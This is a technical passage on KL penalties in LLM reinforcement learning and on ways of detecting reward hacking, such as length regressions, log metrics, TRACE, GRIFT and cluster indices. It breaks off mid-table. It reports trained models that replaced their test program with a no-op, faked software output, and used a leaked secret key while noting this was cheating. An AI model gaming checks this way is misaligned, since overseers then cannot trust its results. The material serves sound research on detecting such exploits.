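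Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive a guarantee that shows why this matters more in long responses. Let $\mu$ be the sampling model, $\pi$ the model in training and $J$ the average reward:

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) \ \ge\ L_\mu(\pi) - 2\,\xi\,T(T-1)\,D_{\max}^2$$

Here $L_\mu(\pi)$ is the improvement the trainer estimates from the sampled responses, $\xi$ is the largest possible absolute reward, and $T$ is the maximum length in tokens. $D_{\max}$ is the largest total variation distance between the two models' next-token distributions at any position. Total variation is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

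With rewards between 0 and 1, responses of 1,000 tokens and a distance of only 0.001, the last term is about 2. This is more than the largest possible gain, so improvement is no longer guaranteed. This is a worst case, and real training often succeeds far outside the range where improvement is guaranteed. But the term grows with the square of the response length, and agents that use tools produce very long responses.

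A severe case occurred in the training of GLM-5, which reads long texts by selecting the 2,048 most relevant earlier positions. Some fast selection routines can return different sets for the same input, and with them performance fell drastically after a few reinforcement-learning steps. A slower routine that always returns the same set fixed the problem. A penalty on distance from the reference model does not address this kind of mismatch.

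### Masking tokens instead of penalising drift

Qi and colleagues object that the ratio GRPO clips, between a token's current probability and its probability when sampled, says little about how much the distribution has changed. They give two examples, shown here with a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 and a limit of 0.1 on the probability moved:

| Probability when sampled | Probability now | Ratio | Effect of clipping | Probability moved | Effect of the 0.1 limit |
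|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | stops further increase | 0.0099 | allows it |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | allows further decrease | 0.19 | stops it |

Clipping blocks the harmless change and lets the large one through. Their replacement, divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), multiplies each token's contribution to the objective by a mask, which *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) writes as

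$$M_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat{A}_t(\rho_t - 1) > 0 \text{ and } D_t > \delta \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\rho_t$ is the probability ratio, $D_t$ the divergence between the two models at that position and $\delta$ a threshold. The first condition holds when the update would push the token's probability further from the sampling model. A token is therefore dropped only if the models are already too far apart and the update would widen the gap. Updates that bring them back together still count.

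Computing $D_t$ over the whole vocabulary is impractical, partly because generation software usually returns only the few highest probabilities at each step. The version that needs the least computation uses only the sampled token and sets $D_t$ to the absolute difference between its two probabilities, $|\pi(y_t) - \mu(y_t)|$.

GLM-5 uses a narrower test. It computes each token's probability with the same parameters in the training software and the generation software, and ignores the token if one probability is more than twice the other. Because the parameters are identical, the ratio measures only numerical mismatch between the two, while DPPO's divergence also includes changes to the policy from training since sampling. *GLM-5* writes the limit as β = 2, but this β is unrelated to the KL coefficient.

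Neither mask measures drift from the reference model. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.05 under the reference model, each update raises it by 0.05, and the sampling model receives the new parameters after each update. DPPO with a threshold of 0.1 never masks anything, so a log of masked tokens would stay empty. Yet after 18 updates the probability is 0.95, and if the other tokens shrink in proportion, the KL from the reference model at that position is 2.65 nats.

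The mask does not even bound the distance between the two current models over a whole response. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that small deviations accumulate along the text, since each token depends on all those before it. It therefore limits the average divergence up to each token, so later tokens can diverge less when earlier ones have diverged a lot.

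### The TMax trade-off

In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) give the clearest report of what a KL penalty does in long tasks. They trained open Qwen models to work in a command line, with up to 64 tool calls and 65,536 tokens per attempt. Each group contained 32 attempts, and a program checked the outcome. Training often collapsed after about 300 steps. Adding a small KL penalty made the collapses less severe, but runs with the penalty earned less reward overall. The final recipe uses DPPO with a threshold of 0.1 and sets β to zero.

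The paper gives no figures for this comparison, so the size of the trade-off is unknown. It does show that the penalty gave some protection even where the researchers thought numerical mismatch was a main cause of collapse. They also blame the number of turns and slow, overloaded test environments. In pilot experiments, instability grew after 10 turns and did not appear below 5. Lambert, a co-author, considers drift from the sampling model the bigger problem, but the paper does not test that claim.

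Without the penalty, the 9-billion-parameter model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, still rose from 16.1% to 28.8%, according to the paper's first version, from June 2026. The model also improved on mathematics and software repair, which the training tasks did not target.

However, a light manual check found exploits that the original model had not shown. In two attempts at one task, the trained model replaced the program that tested its work with one that did nothing. In other attempts, it wrote a fake version of the software it was supposed to build, which printed plausible output. A later version of the paper describes an attempt at a cipher-breaking task in which the model read the secret key, wrote in its reasoning that this was cheating, and submitted the result anyway. All of these attempts scored zero, so they did not inflate the test results. Ivison and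 colleagues did not check whether models trained with the KL penalty exploited their tasks less.

The training setup could also reward exploits. The researchers did not validate each generated task, and relied on the trainer to discard any task that no attempt solved. This filter removes impossible tasks, but it keeps tasks whose checks can be fooled, because some attempts pass and others fail.

### Measuring without penalising

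A developer who drops the penalty can still measure drift, as the OLMo-2-7B run with β set to zero showed. That run started from a pretrained model with no supervised fine-tuning and used a checkable reward. Lambert links to its public training logs.

Lambert watches the KL curve because a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model. The curve is useful for this even if KL cannot distinguish good drift from bad, and it matters more without a penalty, because nothing in the objective then pulls a damaged policy back. For agents, a developer needs to measure both the distance to the sampling model, which helps to explain sudden collapse, and the distance to the original model, which shows the total change.

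### Shorter answers at small β

Lian's experiments also provide evidence against removing the penalty. As β fell, GRPO's responses to Countdown problems became shorter and less complete, and some contained no reasoning but still earned a positive reward. Lian calls this reward hacking and attributes it to the way GRPO averages its loss.

GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length, the factor $1/|y_i|$ in the objective. DAPO instead divides the sum over all tokens by the total number of tokens in the group. The difference shows in a group of four responses, two correct and two wrong, with lengths of 100 and 400 tokens:

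| Response | Tokens | Advantage | Weight of each token in GRPO | Weight of each token in DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 100 | +1 | +0.0025 | +0.001 |
| Correct, long | 400 | +1 | +0.0006 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, short | 100 | −1 | −0.0025 | −0.001 |
| Wrong, long | 400 | −1 | −0.0006 | −0.001 |

If one correct answer is four times as long as another, GRPO gives each token of the short answer four times the weight of a token in the long one, including the tokens that skip the working and the token that ends the response. If the policy can solve a problem either way, the short way gains probability faster. A KL penalty counters this by pulling the policy back towards the reference model's usual, longer answers, but a small β leaves the bias towards short answers unchecked.

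The same arithmetic favours longer wrong answers, because each token of a long failure is discouraged only a quarter as much. Parascandolo, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *BFS-PO*, report that several studies have seen GRPO encourage longer responses when the advantage is negative. Answers may therefore get shorter on problems that the policy mostly solves and longer on those it mostly fails. The average length of all responses can hide both trends, so developers should log the lengths of correct and incorrect answers separately.

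Whether brevity counts as reward hacking depends on what the developer wanted. The checker rewards a correct result without requiring the working, so a short correct answer may be what a user needs. Brevity is a failure if training was meant to teach general reasoning, or if people need to read the steps. Either way, the bias towards short answers comes from the loss, and developers can correct it there without restoring the KL penalty. In Lian's experiments, DAPO's token-level loss consistently gave longer responses than GRPO's, though these were not always more accurate. Giving more weight to the part of the reward that checks the answer's format also countered the bias.

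TMax fits this explanation. It used β = 0 with a token-level loss, and the model's output per turn grew during training. GLM-5's published loss also has no KL penalty, but it still divides by length, so the conditions for the bias are present.

### Small groups

Lian also found that removing the KL penalty can destabilise training when groups are very small. With two responses per prompt and no penalty, the model performed poorly, moved far from its earlier policy, gave noticeably shorter answers and had much larger gradients. This test used DAPO, so division by length cannot explain the short answers, and GRPO might behave differently.

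The advantage formula suggests why two responses are too few. It discards the size of the difference between their rewards, so any gap gives advantages of +1 and −1. One lucky answer can then produce a full-sized update, and a KL penalty limits its effect. Larger groups reduce this noise by averaging. In Lian's GRPO runs, four responses worked better than two, and eight worked only slightly better than four. Ivison and colleagues found 32 more stable than 8 for long command-line tasks.

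The large recipes that omit the KL penalty also use large groups, with 32 responses per prompt in both TMax and GLM-5. Their results with β = 0 may not carry over to a developer who has the compute for only two or four.

### Where the case is weaker

The evidence for dropping the KL penalty comes mostly from runs with checkable answers, large groups and some other safeguard against sudden divergence. Even in these runs the verifier can be wrong, as it was in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. A penalty would probably not have prevented that failure, because the policy's shift required so little KL divergence. A run with a flawed verifier needs a better verifier or a separate gold measure, whatever its value of β.

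The GLM-5 recipe only partly supports training without a KL penalty when rewards are learned. *GLM-5* reports removing the KL term in its reasoning stage, which covers mathematics, science, code and problems that require tools. Rewards in that stage were right-or-wrong verdicts, though some came from judge models instead of programs. A later stage trained general qualities such as writing and empathy with a mixture of fixed rules, reward models and language-model judges. *GLM-5* warns that its reward models are more open to exploitation, but does not test whether a KL penalty helps prevent this.

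The pull towards an earlier model also returns at the end of GLM-5's training, in a stage meant to recover skills lost along the way. The final checkpoints of earlier stages serve as teachers, and each token's advantage becomes

$$\hat{A}_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)}{\pi(y_t)}$$

The average of this over the policy's own tokens is the negative of the KL from the policy to the teacher, so raising it moves the policy closer to the teacher. But the teachers have already been through supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and if one had learned to exploit its reward, this step would tend to pass the exploit on to the policy.

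For reward models, the most direct evidence is still the PPO experiments of Gao and colleagues, where a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. A developer who drops the penalty when training against a reward model therefore needs another signal for when to stop, such as a falling gold score. A mask on the sampling model or a rising training reward cannot provide that signal.

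## How exploitation shows in outputs and logs

A falling gold score is the clearest sign that training should stop, but computing it usually requires human raters or an expensive judge. Developers therefore also check the policy's responses and the training logs for signs that are easier to measure, of which response length is the easiest.

### Length in DPO

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Park, Rafailov and colleagues showed that DPO can strongly amplify a mild preference for long answers. They trained Pythia 2.8B on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues. The chosen dialogue replies averaged 80 tokens and the rejected ones 76, while the chosen summaries averaged 38 and the rejected ones 35. Yet the trained models' answers were about twice as long on average as those in the data, and a smaller β made them longer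 still.

With β at 0.1 on the dialogues, the answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch, and the win-rate, judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point. With further training, length and KL kept rising but the win-rate did not.

Park and colleagues fitted a straight line predicting DPO's implicit reward from response length. Length explained almost none of the variation among the stored responses, but 30–46% among new answers written by the trained policy. DPO's own logs cover only the stored responses, so they would not have shown this link.

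### What the length regression measures

The length regression in the monitoring procedure comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. Its R² measures how closely the implicit reward tracks answer length. If answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens have log-ratios of 2, 4, 6 and 8 nats, R² is 1 and length accounts for all the variation in the implicit reward. If the log-ratios are 5, 4, 6 and 5, R² is 0.1 and length accounts for only 10% of the variation.

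R² was highest for the smallest model, and at every model size it was higher when the KL budget was tighter. The researchers hypothesise that a model relies on simple features of the data when it has little capacity or a tight KL budget.

A policy can make its answers much longer with little KL divergence from the original model, which makes length easy to exploit when the divergence must stay small. In a simplified example, if a model has a 1% probability of ending its answer after each token, its answers average 100 tokens. Halving that probability doubles the average length but produces a KL divergence of only 0.31 nats over the whole response. The divergence is probably larger in practice because real endings depend on the content, but making answers more accurate is likely to require changes at many more tokens.

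A high R² does not prove that the policy favours length, because the log-ratios of a policy's own responses tend to grow with length even without such a preference. A policy that has drifted evenly by 0.02 nats per token, for reasons unrelated to length, will have an average log-ratio of 2 nats on 100-token answers and 8 nats on 400-token ones. This effect may explain some of the contrast that Park and colleagues found between stored and new answers.

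Repeating the regression on a fixed set of the reference model's responses helps to separate the two explanations. On those responses, drift spread evenly across tokens gives longer answers lower log-ratios, so if longer answers still have higher log-ratios, the policy favours longer answers.

The same regression works for any feature a program can count, such as headings, bullet points or bold text. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), groups verbosity with formatting tricks and inflated politeness. All three are surface traits that go along with high scores without improving the answer.

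### Why a length penalty is not enough

Park and colleagues also changed the loss. They subtracted a charge of α per token from the reward in the KL-penalised objective and repeated the derivation of DPO. If $z$ is the gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, the new loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(z + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\big]$$

With α at 0.01 and a chosen response 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, the extra term is 0.5. At the start of training, when $z$ is zero, this term alone gives the preference a probability of 62%, and the pair's weight in the gradient falls from 0.50 to 0.38. If the chosen response is 50 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.62. The policy therefore learns more from pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer.

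On the dialogues, the penalised model's win-rate rose steadily over two epochs and finished above ordinary DPO's. Its KL was less than 40% of ordinary DPO's, and its answers were almost half as long. In a wider comparison, penalised runs with a small β matched the answer length of ordinary runs with β at 0.5, but had higher KL and win-rates. Length is therefore a poor proxy for KL, and a developer should track both. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proposes another correction, which shortened responses by 10–40% compared with DPO.

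However, controlling length did not remove over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* applied the length penalty to a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on summaries, and the win-rate still rose and then fell as KL grew. Compared with the unpenalised model, the penalised model did worse at low KL, and its decline may have been worse too.

The length penalty corrects for length, but probability can still move to responses outside the dataset that have other flaws. Normal answer length is therefore weak evidence that a DPO model is sound.

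### Reading a GRPO log

GRPO scores new responses at every step, so its logs contain more clues than DPO's. Hugging Face's trainer records the reward, the response length and the entropy of the policy's token predictions. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads probability across the possible next tokens. With four possible tokens, equal probabilities give an entropy of 1.39 nats, while probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give 0.17.

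The table lists four patterns that can accompany exploitation. Each can also have an innocent cause.

| Pattern | Possible exploitation | Innocent cause | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward rises while entropy falls | Responses converge on one template that the reward favours | The policy is more confident in correct answers | Read several responses to the same prompt |
| Length shifts | The policy pads its answers or skips the working | The loss favours some lengths, or the prompts have changed | Compare lengths for passing and failing answers |
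| Truncation rises | Responses repeat themselves up to the token limit | Useful reasoning has outgrown the limit | Raise the limit for a few prompts |
| Reward variance within groups vanishes | Every response uses the same exploit | The policy solves the prompts every time, or never | Score a sample with a measure kept out of training |

Length is the hardest of these signals to interpret, because GRPO's original loss can shorten answers by itself when β is small. According to Hugging Face's documentation, dividing the loss by the total number of tokens, as DAPO does, reduces this length bias but doesn't eliminate it. Dividing by a constant removes it. For agents, the length metrics count only the tokens the model writes, so a policy that hands more work to its tools can appear to be writing shorter answers.

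Some metric names are easy to misread. "completions/clipped_ratio" is the share of responses that hit the token limit, while the "clip_ratio" metrics concern clipped probability ratios. The average length of "terminated" responses excludes those that hit the limit. Suppose terminated responses average 400 tokens and the limit is 1,000. If the share of responses that hit the limit rises from 20% to 40%, the overall average rises from 520 to 640 tokens, but the terminated average stays at 400.

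The "reward_std" metric is also easy to misread because it covers the whole batch. If all responses to half the prompts pass and all responses to the other half fail, it is about 0.5, the maximum for rewards of 0 or 1, even though no group contains any difference to learn from. The "frac_reward_zero_std" metric would reveal this, because it would be 1.

When a run combines several rewards, the average of each reward is often the most useful line in the log. If accuracy stays at 0.4 while a reward for correct formatting climbs from 0.2 to 1.0, the total rises from 0.6 to 1.4 even though the model has not improved at the task.

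Controlled comparisons suggest that surface measures rarely reveal whether a model is exploiting a loophole. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained models with and without access to a loophole and found that reasoning length and KL moved in similar ways in both. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, compared individual responses and found no clear difference in length or gradient norm between those that exploited a loophole and those that did not. Suspicious logs are a reason to examine the responses, but normal logs are only weak evidence that the model isn't exploiting a loophole.

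### Following each prompt between checkpoints

A developer can learn more from a judge by having it score replies to the same prompts at successive checkpoints and checking whether its scores move in the same direction as the proxy reward. Abahana (2026) did this in *When RLHF Fails* for models about the size of GPT-2, trained on Anthropic's dialogue prompts. The runs used PPO with various KL penalties, PPO with a penalty for reward-model uncertainty, and DPO. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each reply for helpfulness from 1 to 10.

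The study classifies each prompt by whether the proxy reward and the first judge's score rose or fell between two checkpoints. The table gives the counts for PPO without a KL penalty, which the study calls aggressive PPO.

| Proxy reward | Judge's score | Label | Changes (of 256) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Stable alignment | 26 |
| Up | Down | Reward hacking | 37 |
| Down | Down | Optimisation collapse | 27 |
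| Down | Up | Proxy under-alignment | 30 |
| Same | Same | Conservative stagnation | 10 |
| Only one moved | | Mixed | 126 |

Reward hacking made up 14.45% of the changes, the highest rate of any setting. In one example, from a run with the uncertainty penalty, the model first named H&R Block and TurboTax in a reply about tax software. Two hundred steps later, it recommended the invented products "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The proxy reward rose, while the judges' scores fell from 6 and 7 to 2 and 4.

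In 3 of 12 settings, no change between checkpoint averages counted as reward hacking, although changes on individual prompts did. Averaging over 64 prompts can hide a few badly damaged answers among many small improvements. 38 of the 64 prompts showed reward hacking more than once.

The 14.45% figure needs to be compared with chance, though. Among the 120 changes in which both scores moved, the four combinations of rises and falls occurred 26, 37, 27 and 30 times. If each score had risen or fallen independently at random, each combination would have occurred about 30 times, and deviations this large would arise by chance about half the time. Sampling a new reply from the same model can also change both scores, and the study counted any change larger than a hundred-millionth of a point.

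A developer who uses the method can estimate this noise by sampling two sets of replies from one checkpoint and classifying the differences between them. A rate of hacking is evidence that the policy has changed only if it is above that level.

The uncertainty penalty lowered the rate to about 11%, but the confidence intervals for the reduction included zero. The two judges' average scores moved in opposite directions in 14 of 31 changes between checkpoints, but in only 1 when Abahana ignored movements of less than 0.1 points.

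### Predicting the failures

Abahana also tested whether the state of a prompt before a change could predict reward hacking, using a logistic regression on features including the earlier proxy reward, judge scores, KL, reply length and repetition. Its ROC AUC was 0.821, so it ranked a random case of hacking above a random other change 82% of the time. Its average precision, which reflects how many of the highest-ranked changes are real cases, was only 0.256. Random guessing would score about 0.066, the share of hacking cases in the test set.

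The test set held 576 changes, of which 38 were reward hacking. At the chosen threshold, the model flagged 180 changes, including 30 of the 38, so five out of six flags were false alarms. Using the flags to choose which prompts to check first could save some judge calls, but the model could not certify a run as safe.

Even this may overstate the predictive power. The strongest predictors of hacking included a high judge score and a low proxy reward beforehand. Noisy scores tend to return towards their average, so a high judge score is likely to fall and a low proxy reward to rise. The study labels this pattern as hacking. The random split also placed changes from the same prompts and training runs in both the training and test sets, so the result doesn't show that the model would work on new prompts.

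The study is not evidence that DPO avoids reward hacking, either. None of the 512 changes in the DPO and supervised fine-tuning settings counted as hacking, but in 418 of them neither score moved, most likely because the replies had not changed, and a policy that barely changes has little opportunity to exploit anything. The other 94 were mixed. The study did not include GRPO.

### TRACE: how early the answer passes

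Some exploits leave nothing for a judge to notice. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer, and the text can look sound even if the answer came from a leaked solution. TRACE, the method proposed by Wang, Joshi and colleagues, relies on the idea that exploiting a loophole usually takes less work than solving the problem. It tests how much of the reasoning the model needs before its answer passes:

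1. Cut the chain of thought off at several points, such as after 10%, 20% and 30% of its length.
2. At each point, add a marker that ends the reasoning and forces the model to answer. For mathematics, the researchers sampled five answers at each point.
3. Compute the average proxy reward of these forced answers.
4. Plot that reward against the share of reasoning used. The area under the curve is the TRACE score.
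5. Flag the response if its score exceeds the average for the policy before reinforcement learning.

Suppose a model answers after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its reasoning. If its pass rates are 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, the area under the pass-rate curve is about 0.28. A model that has read the answer in the prompt might have pass rates of 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1, for an area of about 0.98, because its later reasoning has almost no effect on the result.

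The researchers planted two kinds of loophole in mathematics problems. In one, the correct answer appeared in the prompt disguised as a problem number. In the other, the verifier accepted any negative number. They labelled exploitation of the first by replacing the leaked answer with a wrong one and checking whether the model then failed. For the second, they rescored the response with a correct verifier.

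TRACE detected cheating better than a language model that read the chains of thought for signs of it. The two were compared using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when a detector misses few cases and raises few false alarms. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the leaked answers, TRACE scored nearly 1.0 and the language model about 0.7. On programming problems, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the language model below 0.1. When only a quarter of the mathematics data contained the leak, TRACE still scored above 0.8.

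The method can also help locate an unknown loophole. The researchers sorted responses into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model to compare them, which identified the planted problem number. When they grouped the responses by the reader's verdicts instead, the comparison did not reveal the loophole.

Most of these experiments trained models with RLOO, a reinforcement-learning method related to GRPO. The GRPO test used one 3-billion-parameter model and reported how the TRACE score changed during training. The score rose sharply once the model began exploiting the loophole, and fell in a model trained without the loophole. This suggests that TRACE works with GRPO, but the test did not measure how accurately it classifies individual responses.

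### Where TRACE fails

TRACE needs a task that requires reasoning and a reward that it can compute for a forced answer. If a model can guess the answer, as in multiple-choice questions, an early pass is normal. Overthinking also raises the TRACE score, because a model may settle on the right answer early and keep writing. Wang, Joshi and colleagues suggest correcting for this by comparing the trained and initial models on clean problems.

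The threshold assumes that the initial policy does not exploit the flaw. If it already does, as in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, the threshold starts too high and TRACE misses cases. The researchers also expect that training against the score would teach models to pass only after the full chain of thought, so the score should be used for monitoring, not in the reward.

A later comparison by Wang, Pham and colleagues found TRACE less accurate. They tested it on checkpoints from when exploitation was spreading but not yet universal. Its F1 was about 0.6 on programming and on multiple-choice logic questions, and at most 0.53 in the early steps on mathematics.

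The paper's own method, GRIFT, scored about 0.8 on the first two tasks. For each response, it computes the gradient that would make that response more likely, using small trainable add-ons in five of the model's layers, and compresses it into a short vector. It then sorts the vectors into two clusters, and a strong language model identifies the cluster of exploits from 16 examples of each. GRIFT became less accurate when more than 90% of the responses were exploits, because its clustering method tends to produce groups of similar size.

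The difference mattered when the researchers used the detectors to choose responses for further training. Without intervention, the loophole cut true accuracy on mathematics from 48.4% to 5.7%. Training on responses that GRIFT classified as honest gave 37.1%, compared with 35.0% for TRACE and 32.0% for a random choice among responses with correct answers. On programming, training on responses selected with TRACE gave 15.4%, lower than the 19.6% of the checkpoint where this training started, so a detector that is accurate enough to flag exploitation may not be accurate enough to filter training data.

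### The Cluster Separation Index

Open-ended answers have no verifier to run on a truncated response. For these, in *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) look for outliers inside a reward model of the same name. The model first converts each response into a compact vector. Training penalises information in the vector that doesn't help to predict people's preferences, a technique known as an information bottleneck. This is meant to make the distances between vectors reflect differences that matter to people.

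The Cluster Separation Index (CSI) compares the policy with the supervised fine-tuned model in this space:

1. Generate responses from both models and convert them into vectors.
2. Group the policy's vectors into clusters $C_i$ and find the centre of each.
3. Measure the distance $d_i$ from each centre to the nearest response of the fine-tuned model.
4. Multiply each distance by the number of responses in the cluster and add up the results:

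$$\text{CSI} = \sum_i |C_i|\, d_i$$

Suppose 85 responses form a cluster at a distance of 0.5 and 15 form another at a distance of 1, giving an index of 57.5. If five responses from the first cluster move to a new cluster at a distance of 12, the index doubles to 115, although 95% of the responses have not changed. Because the index is a sum, it also grows with the number of responses, so a developer should keep that number fixed.

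The researchers trained Vicuna-7B, an older chat model, with PPO against an ordinary reward model. The index jumped between steps 600 and 700, when outliers appeared, and stayed high afterwards. Most of the responses that GPT-4 labelled as over-optimised, because they were too cautious, ignored the request or repeated themselves meaninglessly, were outliers. The same pattern appeared with prompts from 16 datasets.

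Their early-stopping rule halts training when the latest change in the index is more than 10 times the average of all previous changes. If the earlier changes averaged 3, a change of 31 would stop the run. The rule suits a sudden collapse like the one in the experiment. But if an exploit spreads gradually and the index rises by the same amount each time, the ratio stays at 1 and the rule never triggers.

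The Cluster Separation Index (CSI) depends on the reward model having an information bottleneck. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal space did not reliably correspond to over-optimised responses, so a developer who trains against an ordinary reward model must train a second one, with a bottleneck, to use the CSI. Miao, Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the index reacts with some delay and requires generating responses to test prompts. They report no rate of missed cases or false alarms, and GPT-4, rather than people, labelled the over-optimised responses.

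*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) replaces the sum with a proportion, the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability. The detector fits a normal distribution to the fine-tuned model's vectors and flags any policy response whose vector lies farther out than 99% of that distribution. The metric is the share of responses flagged, so it doesn't depend on the number of prompts. Its baseline is about 1%, the share of the fine-tuned model's own responses that should be flagged if the normal distribution fits.

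Both measures are distances from an earlier model, so they share part of KL's weakness. A bottleneck should make them less sensitive to harmless changes in wording, but a good type of answer that the fine-tuned model never gave could also appear as an outlier. Both were tested with PPO and learned reward models. Since they need only responses, a developer could apply them to DPO or GRPO, but would first have to read the flagged responses to check that they are worse.

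## Whether win-rate gains hold under a different judge

Developers usually judge preference training as a whole by the rise in win-rate, although reading individual responses can reveal a bad habit. The rise may come from better answers or from a bias specific to one judging procedure. To find out which, a developer can keep the models fixed and change one part of the procedure at a time: how it treats length, which model judges, the order of the answers, or whether a model judges at all. The before-and-after comparisons of this kind come from DPO, not GRPO.

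### How much of a gain could be chance

If every comparison ends in a win or a loss, a win-rate $p$ measured on $n$ prompts has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, that is 1.8 percentage points for a win-rate near 50% and about 1 point for one near 8%. AlpacaEval's judge gives probabilities instead of wins or losses, which can make the error smaller but not larger.

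The difference between two independent win-rates near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 points. A model before and after DPO, however, answers the same prompts against the same opponent, so a developer can compare the verdicts prompt by prompt. The standard error of the gain $g$ is then

$$\text{SE}(g) = \sqrt{\frac{D - g^2}{n}}$$

where $D$ is the share of prompts on which the verdict changes. Suppose DPO turns 12% of prompts from losses into wins and 8% from wins into losses. The gain is 4 points and its standard error 1.6, so the gain is 2.5 standard errors from zero. Treating the two win-rates as independent would put it at only 1.6. If the verdict changed on half of the prompts, pairing would bring no benefit.

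This error accounts only for the choice of prompts. A second training run with another random seed could give a different gain, and adding more prompts would not correct a judge's bias.

### Removing length with a regression

DPO tends to lengthen responses, and judges tend to prefer long ones. The length-controlled win-rate estimates what the result would be if the model and its opponent wrote equally long answers. To compute it, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict:

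$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta}{\text{std}(\Delta)}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The first term, $\theta_m - \theta_b$, is the difference in general strength between the model $m$ and the opponent $b$. In the second, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between their answers, and $\phi$ is how strongly that difference affects the judge's verdicts. The tanh flattens out, so a very long answer gains little more than a fairly long one. The last term accounts for the difficulty of each prompt, $\gamma_x$. After fitting, the program removes the length term and averages the resulting predictions over all prompts.

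Suppose the strength term is −0.4, $\phi$ is 0.8, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's. Ignoring difficulty, the regression predicts a 55% chance of winning, compared with 40% without the length term.

Correcting for length made the score much harder to manipulate. Telling GPT-4 to be detailed rather than concise had raised its raw win-rate by 41 points, but it raised the length-controlled win-rate by less than 10, from 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous models, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. One leaderboard entry, which combined DPO with choosing the best of 16 answers, wrote answers 28% longer than the opponent's, and its win-rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0% after the correction.

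The regression can separate length from strength only if a model's answers are sometimes long and sometimes short, and *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check this. In the example above, if every answer were longer by one standard deviation, a strength of +0.2 with no length effect would fit the data as well as a strength of −0.4 with a large length effect. Dubois and colleagues add a mild penalty on large values of $\phi$ to stop developers from gaming the correction by cutting off weak answers. When the data fit both explanations equally well, this penalty makes the regression attribute more of the result to strength. A policy that DPO has made uniformly wordy may therefore keep some of its length advantage.

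### Matching lengths directly

Another approach is to compare each model's answer with a reference answer of similar length. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write five reference answers to each AlpacaEval prompt, one in each 200-word band from 0–200 to 800–1,000. GPT-4 then judged each model's answer against the reference from the same band.

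They applied this test to Tülu 2, a family of open models, before and after DPO. DPO had lengthened the average answer by 39–45%.

| Model size | DPO gain, ordinary opponent | DPO gain, matched length | Share of points kept | Share of log-odds kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4.73 points | 3.20 points | 68% | 53% |
| 13 billion | 6.47 points | 5.10 points | 79% | 56% |
| 70 billion | 8.33 points | 6.96 points | 84% | 67% |

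Most of the win-rate gain remains under a different judge. The loss is between 1.4 and 1.5 percentage points at every model size, so the share that remains is higher for larger models mainly because their gains were larger to begin with.

The last column gives the share of each gain that remains after matching lengths, with gains measured as changes in log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Matching lengths also raises the scores of the models without DPO. For the smallest model, DPO raises the score from 3.60% to 8.33% before matching and from 5.84% to 9.04% after, which is about half the gain in log-odds. Between a third and a half of the apparent improvement in strength therefore depended on the length of the opponent's answers.

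The drop of about 1.5 points is within sampling error for any single model. It appears at all three model sizes, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although the three tests share the same prompts and judge.

Hu and colleagues also asked people to compare answers from GPT-4 under three instructions. The "quality enhancement" prompt asks for a detailed, relevant and logical answer.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | People, ordinary opponent | Length-controlled estimate | People, matched length | GPT-4 as judge, matched length |
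|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Quality enhancement | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

They conclude that the length-controlled win-rate is unreliable because it differs from the human result in the second column by 7 to 24 points. That comparison is unfair to the method, which tries to estimate the result at equal length. Compared with human verdicts at matched length, its errors are 2 to 10 points. The error for quality enhancement still matters, because the regression shows no improvement over GPT-4's ordinary answers, while human judges find one of about 9 points. Removing the effect of length can also remove the value of the extra content.

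### When the correction enlarges the gain

Length control does not always reduce the win-rate gain from DPO. *SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports raw and length-controlled win-rates for four open chat models before and after ordinary DPO.

| Model | Raw win-rate | Change | Length-controlled win-rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
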